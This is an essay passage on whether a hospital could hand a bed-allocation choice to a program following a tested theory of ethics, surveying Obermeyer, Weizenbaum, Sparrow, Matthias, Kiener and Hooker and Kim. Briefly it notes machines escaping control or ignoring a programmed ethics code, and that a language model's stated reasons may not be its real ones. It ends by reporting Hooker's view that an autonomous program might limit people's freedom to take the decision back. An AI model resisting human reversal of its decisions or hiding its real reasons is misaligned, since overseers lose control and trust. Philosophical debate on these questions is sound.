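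A staged plan also depends on someone noticing the harm. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. It scored patients by how much their treatment was likely to cost. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, so checking them against the bills would not have revealed a problem. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Selecting patients by illness instead of cost would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

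Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure, but only if people know they have something to complain about. A patient passed over for extra care would probably never have heard of the program. The family of someone who died in an ordinary ward may not know that a bed was free upstairs, or that a computer assigned it to somebody else.

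## Whether a tested theory would be enough

Suppose philosophers produce a theory of ethics that passes every test anyone can devise, and the theory implies that Ben should get the bed. Engineers write a program, prove that it follows the theory, and give it complete records. Premise 6 is then false, so the main argument no longer gives the hospital a reason to wait. But the argument concludes only that a tested theory is necessary for ceding the decision, which leaves open whether it is enough.

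Some critics think that people should keep certain decisions even then, because the people affected are owed more than a right choice. A complete theory of ethics might support this view by implying both that Ben should get the bed and that a doctor should make that decision. Testers who checked only which patient the program picked would then miss that a doctor should have made the choice.

### Deciding and choosing

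Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, came to believe that computers should never make important decisions. According to Just Tech's summary of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding, which is calculation that people can eventually program, from choosing, which comes from judgment and can take account of non-mathematical factors such as emotions. He thought computers would always lack the compassion and wisdom that judgment needs.

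In the hospital example, working out that Ben has more to gain than Ana counts as deciding, while settling whether the larger gain matters more than the promise counts as choosing. But if a tested theory settled the second question too, a computer could calculate the answer. The distinction therefore seems to depend on there being no such theory, so it can't show that one wouldn't be enough.

Weizenbaum had another objection that does not depend on what computers can calculate. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, reviewed the book and could not see what was wrong with psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) answered that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders but harms the patient in other ways. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. He wrote that a surgeon has to keep some psychological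 distance while cutting but should still see the patient as a whole person.

Weizenbaum's objection is partly a prediction that patients would feel like objects if a program assigned their beds, and researchers could test it by comparing them with patients whose beds a doctor assigned. If the first group did feel like objects, a good theory of ethics would count that as a harm, and the hospital would have a reason to leave the choice to doctors. The harm to human culture that Weizenbaum also feared would be much harder to measure. His objection makes a tested theory insufficient only if the theory, or the people applying it, overlook these harms. He probably would not have wanted the theory anyway, because he did not believe people need expert guidance on moral questions.

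### The life behind the words

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) asks readers to imagine Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, his father will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam can't decide, so he installs an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists. The app gives the advice that a panel of experts would give, and Adam follows it and sleeps well.

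Two other people in the paper rely on outside help. Brian uses an app to work out what it would cost to pay off a mortgage, and Charles lets a mechanic decide how to repair his car. Their behaviour seems sensible, while Sparrow calls Adam's a caricature of moral reasoning. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow explains that anyone competent could do Brian's calculation for him. If the answer is wrong, Brian can tell himself that he made the best choice he could with the information he had. But a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. If Adam comes to think that he chose wrongly, he will feel remorse, and it won't help that the app gave good advice.

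The value of moral advice also depends on who gives it. People listen to someone who has faced a similar choice and lived with it, but may learn little from the same words from someone else. Sparrow observes that a sentiment can be profound coming from an exemplary person and banal on a tea towel. A machine has no life to give its words this authority, and Sparrow struggles to imagine a machine that could feel remorse. He concludes that machines cannot be moral, however people program them.

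Gogoshin (2023) changes the story in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*. Hal, an AI system, has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is distraught and has little time, and nobody else knows him as well. He accepts Hal's help and takes responsibility for the result. Gogoshin thinks this Adam does not deserve criticism, and adds that even a message on a tea towel can be worth taking seriously. The new story is persuasive, but Hal helps by telling Adam what fits Adam's own values, and a hospital program couldn't use that method to decide which of two patients gets a bed they both need.

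Adam approves the choice in both stories, so strictly speaking he hasn't ceded it. Sparrow's complaint would apply equally to a doctor who approved every choice the bed program made without thinking about any of them, so requiring a human signature would not resolve the complaint.

The complaint is less convincing when applied to the decision about who gets the bed. Adam is choosing for his own father, whereas the doctor on duty may never have met Ana or Ben. If her shift ends, a colleague can take over the decision, and most people would be troubled if the result depended on the life story of the doctor who decided. The promise is different because, if the bed goes to Ben, the doctor who made the promise owes Ana an apology that neither a colleague nor a program could quite make on the doctor's behalf.

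Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, points out that critics such as Sparrow do not always make clear what they are denying. They might mean only that machines cannot be full moral agents, or also that machines cannot reliably behave as morality requires. The hospital needs only reliable behaviour, and Sparrow accepts that engineers can build machines that do better or worse at goals set in advance. If a tested theory set those goals, Sparrow's argument would show that the people who use the program remain responsible for using it, not that the program picks the wrong patient. The theory would therefore not be enough to relieve them of that choice. Sparrow also denies that moral truths work like scientific ones, and on this view a testable theory is irrelevant to whether a machine can be moral.

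### Who answers for the harm

Sparrow holds that if a machine faces a moral question that nobody anticipated, its designers or users become responsible for what it does. Matthias had argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that holding them responsible would often be unjust, because people are responsible only for what they can control. For example, someone who burns down the house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

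A machine that keeps learning fits neither case, because it changes its own behaviour in ways neither its maker nor its user can predict. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Because the lift learns by trial and error, some errors are part of how it works. Knowing that 97 percent of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't identify who should answer for the one that failed. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

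A tested theory of ethics could help to close this gap, because the gap comes from unpredictability. If engineers have proved that the bed program applies a fixed theory, the hospital can work out what the program will do with any pair of records, and so controls it much as a householder controls a candle. But the gap reopens if the program forecasts survival with a neural network that keeps learning from new patients, and no theory of ethics can prevent that.

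In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener denies that there is a gap. He starts with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be appalling if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation, and perhaps an apology. Kiener calls this being morally answerable. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind, even if they took every reasonable precaution.

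Many people can meet this condition when an AI system causes harm. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designed a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for safe conditions. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but Carol and Dan must both answer for it. Kiener therefore thinks the difficulty is an abundance of responsible people rather than a lack of them.

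This is a good reply if Ana's family want someone to explain what happened. If they want someone to blame, Kiener may be unable to name anyone, though there may also be nobody to blame when a careful doctor's treatment fails. Having many responsible people also has a practical drawback, because each can apologise and then shift the responsibility to the others.

The hospital can deal with compensation separately by agreeing, before the program starts, who will pay for its mistakes. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Under a British law of 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victims and may then reclaim the money from whoever was liable. This protects the victims but doesn't show that anyone was morally at fault.

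So the responsibility gap means that a tested theory is not enough for machines that nobody can predict, unless people accept one of these replies. Neither reply requires a theory of ethics, because Dan can owe an explanation and an insurer can owe money whether consequentialism or deontology is true.

### Right choices without reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, whose argument against autonomous weapons drew on McDowell and Dancy, had a second objection that would apply even if we had a perfect theory of ethics. Simpson (2024) summarises and then rejects it in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*. The objection is that using such weapons would be wrong even if they made moral decisions as well as people do, because they cannot act for the right reasons. The three philosophers compare the weapons with a soldier who obeys the laws of war but fights because he hates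 the enemy's race, and with a sociopath whom moral reasons do not move. Such soldiers might attack the same targets as a good soldier, yet few people would want an army to recruit them.

Two doctors at the hospital might both give Ben the bed, one because Ben has more to gain and the other because she dislikes Ana. The second doctor seems to wrong Ana, although Ana would have lost the bed anyway. The program has neither motive, which makes it more like the sociopath than the racist. According to *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022), this can count in a machine's favour. Soldiers sometimes act for bad reasons, so a weapon that cannot do so may be preferable to a soldier who will probably act for good ones.

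Another reply is that the people affected are owed a good outcome, not a motive. A sprinkler that puts out a fire does not wrong the people it saves by not caring about them. The people who installed it had good reasons for what it does, and the hospital committee could have equally good reasons for adopting the theory that its program follows. The comparison is imperfect, because a sprinkler does not choose whom to save, and Ana might reasonably want someone to have considered her in particular.

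Purves and Jenkins, writing later with Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge part of the difficulty when they observe that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a human or a machine kills a soldier. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow suggests that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity, but grants that the strongest version of this argument depends on regarding the robot itself as the killer. That fits awkwardly with the claim in the later paper that human beings do all the ethics involved in using AI. If the commander who sends the robot is the killer, the commander's reasons are what matter, and they may be good.

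If the right-reasons argument succeeds, a tested theory is insufficient, because a program could follow the theory perfectly without acting for the right reasons. But Purves and his co-authors would let a large enough reduction in mistakes outweigh this objection, and a tested theory could help to overcome it by making such a reduction much easier to show.

### Whether acting for reasons is already ethical

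John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim think that a machine that really could act for reasons would have to be ethical. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argue in four steps:

1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
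4. Autonomous actions therefore cannot be unethical.

A hiccup is not an action because it has causes but no reasons. Holding one's breath to stop the hiccups is an action, even if the reason for it is poor. On this account, a machine that merely escapes human control is independent but not autonomous.

The third step relies on the idea that if certain reasons justify an act for one person, they justify it for anyone who has the same reasons. Suppose someone lies just because deceiving people is convenient. If everyone with that reason lied, nobody would believe the lies, so they would deceive no one. Hooker and Kim conclude that the liar's reasons contradict themselves. The office workers who lied to the Nazi police about Anne Frank's hiding place pass the test because they wanted to avoid giving her away, and they would have achieved this even if the police had believed nobody.

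A swindler can accept all of this and still have a coherent plan. He knows that the trick would fail if everyone tried it, but also that not everyone will. His reasons explain the swindle well enough for a jury to convict him. He may be unfair to claim a licence that he would deny to others, but that is a fault in his justification, and the first two steps require only an explanation. Hooker and Kim say that the reasons need not be good or convincing. They could insist that the swindle is not an action, but that would imply that someone could plan a robbery for a year and carry it out without ever acting. Hooker (2018), in an earlier paper with the same title, embraces the idea that all true actions are ethical and thinks that ethical theory would be better without the notion of responsibility.

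Even if the third step is right, the test does not determine who gets the bed. Suppose the hospital breaks its promise to Ana to save the patient with more to gain. If every hospital did this, patients would stop relying on such promises, but hospitals would still save the patients with more to gain. So breaking the promise seems to pass the test for the same reason as the lie about Anne Frank. Keeping the promise also passes, and selling the bed to raise money apparently does too, since all hospitals could raise money this way. Hooker and Kim add a principle against interfering with other agents' plans, but whoever gets the bed, someone else's plan to be treated fails. To rule out the sale, they would probably need something like Hooker's further duty to promote other people's welfare.

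The test also depends on how people describe the reason. Hooker and Kim imagine a driverless ambulance whose rules let it use its siren on non-emergency trips, with a separate rule for each route and time of day. Each rule passes the test on its own because it applies too rarely for other drivers to notice. They argue that the real reason for using the siren is to move patients faster, and that if every ambulance acted on this reason, drivers would learn to ignore sirens. This is sensible, but someone has to identify the real reason. By their account, a neural network's output causes a robot's behaviour but is not a reason for it, so the robot must also give reasons that people can check. If a language model supplies those reasons, they may not be its real ones.

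If Hooker and Kim are right, ethical principles follow from the logic of action, so they don't need to be tested against observation, and premise 5 requires the wrong kind of support. The hospital would still have to validate its program. Hooker and Kim warn that an independent machine can ignore a code of ethics programmed into it, so the hospital would need to confirm that the program was truly autonomous by checking its reasons against ethical principles.

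Hooker argues that people owe autonomous machines respect and may not lock a properly behaving household robot in a closet against its will. If success made the bed program an agent of this kind, the hospital might not be free to take the decision back just because it had changed its mind.
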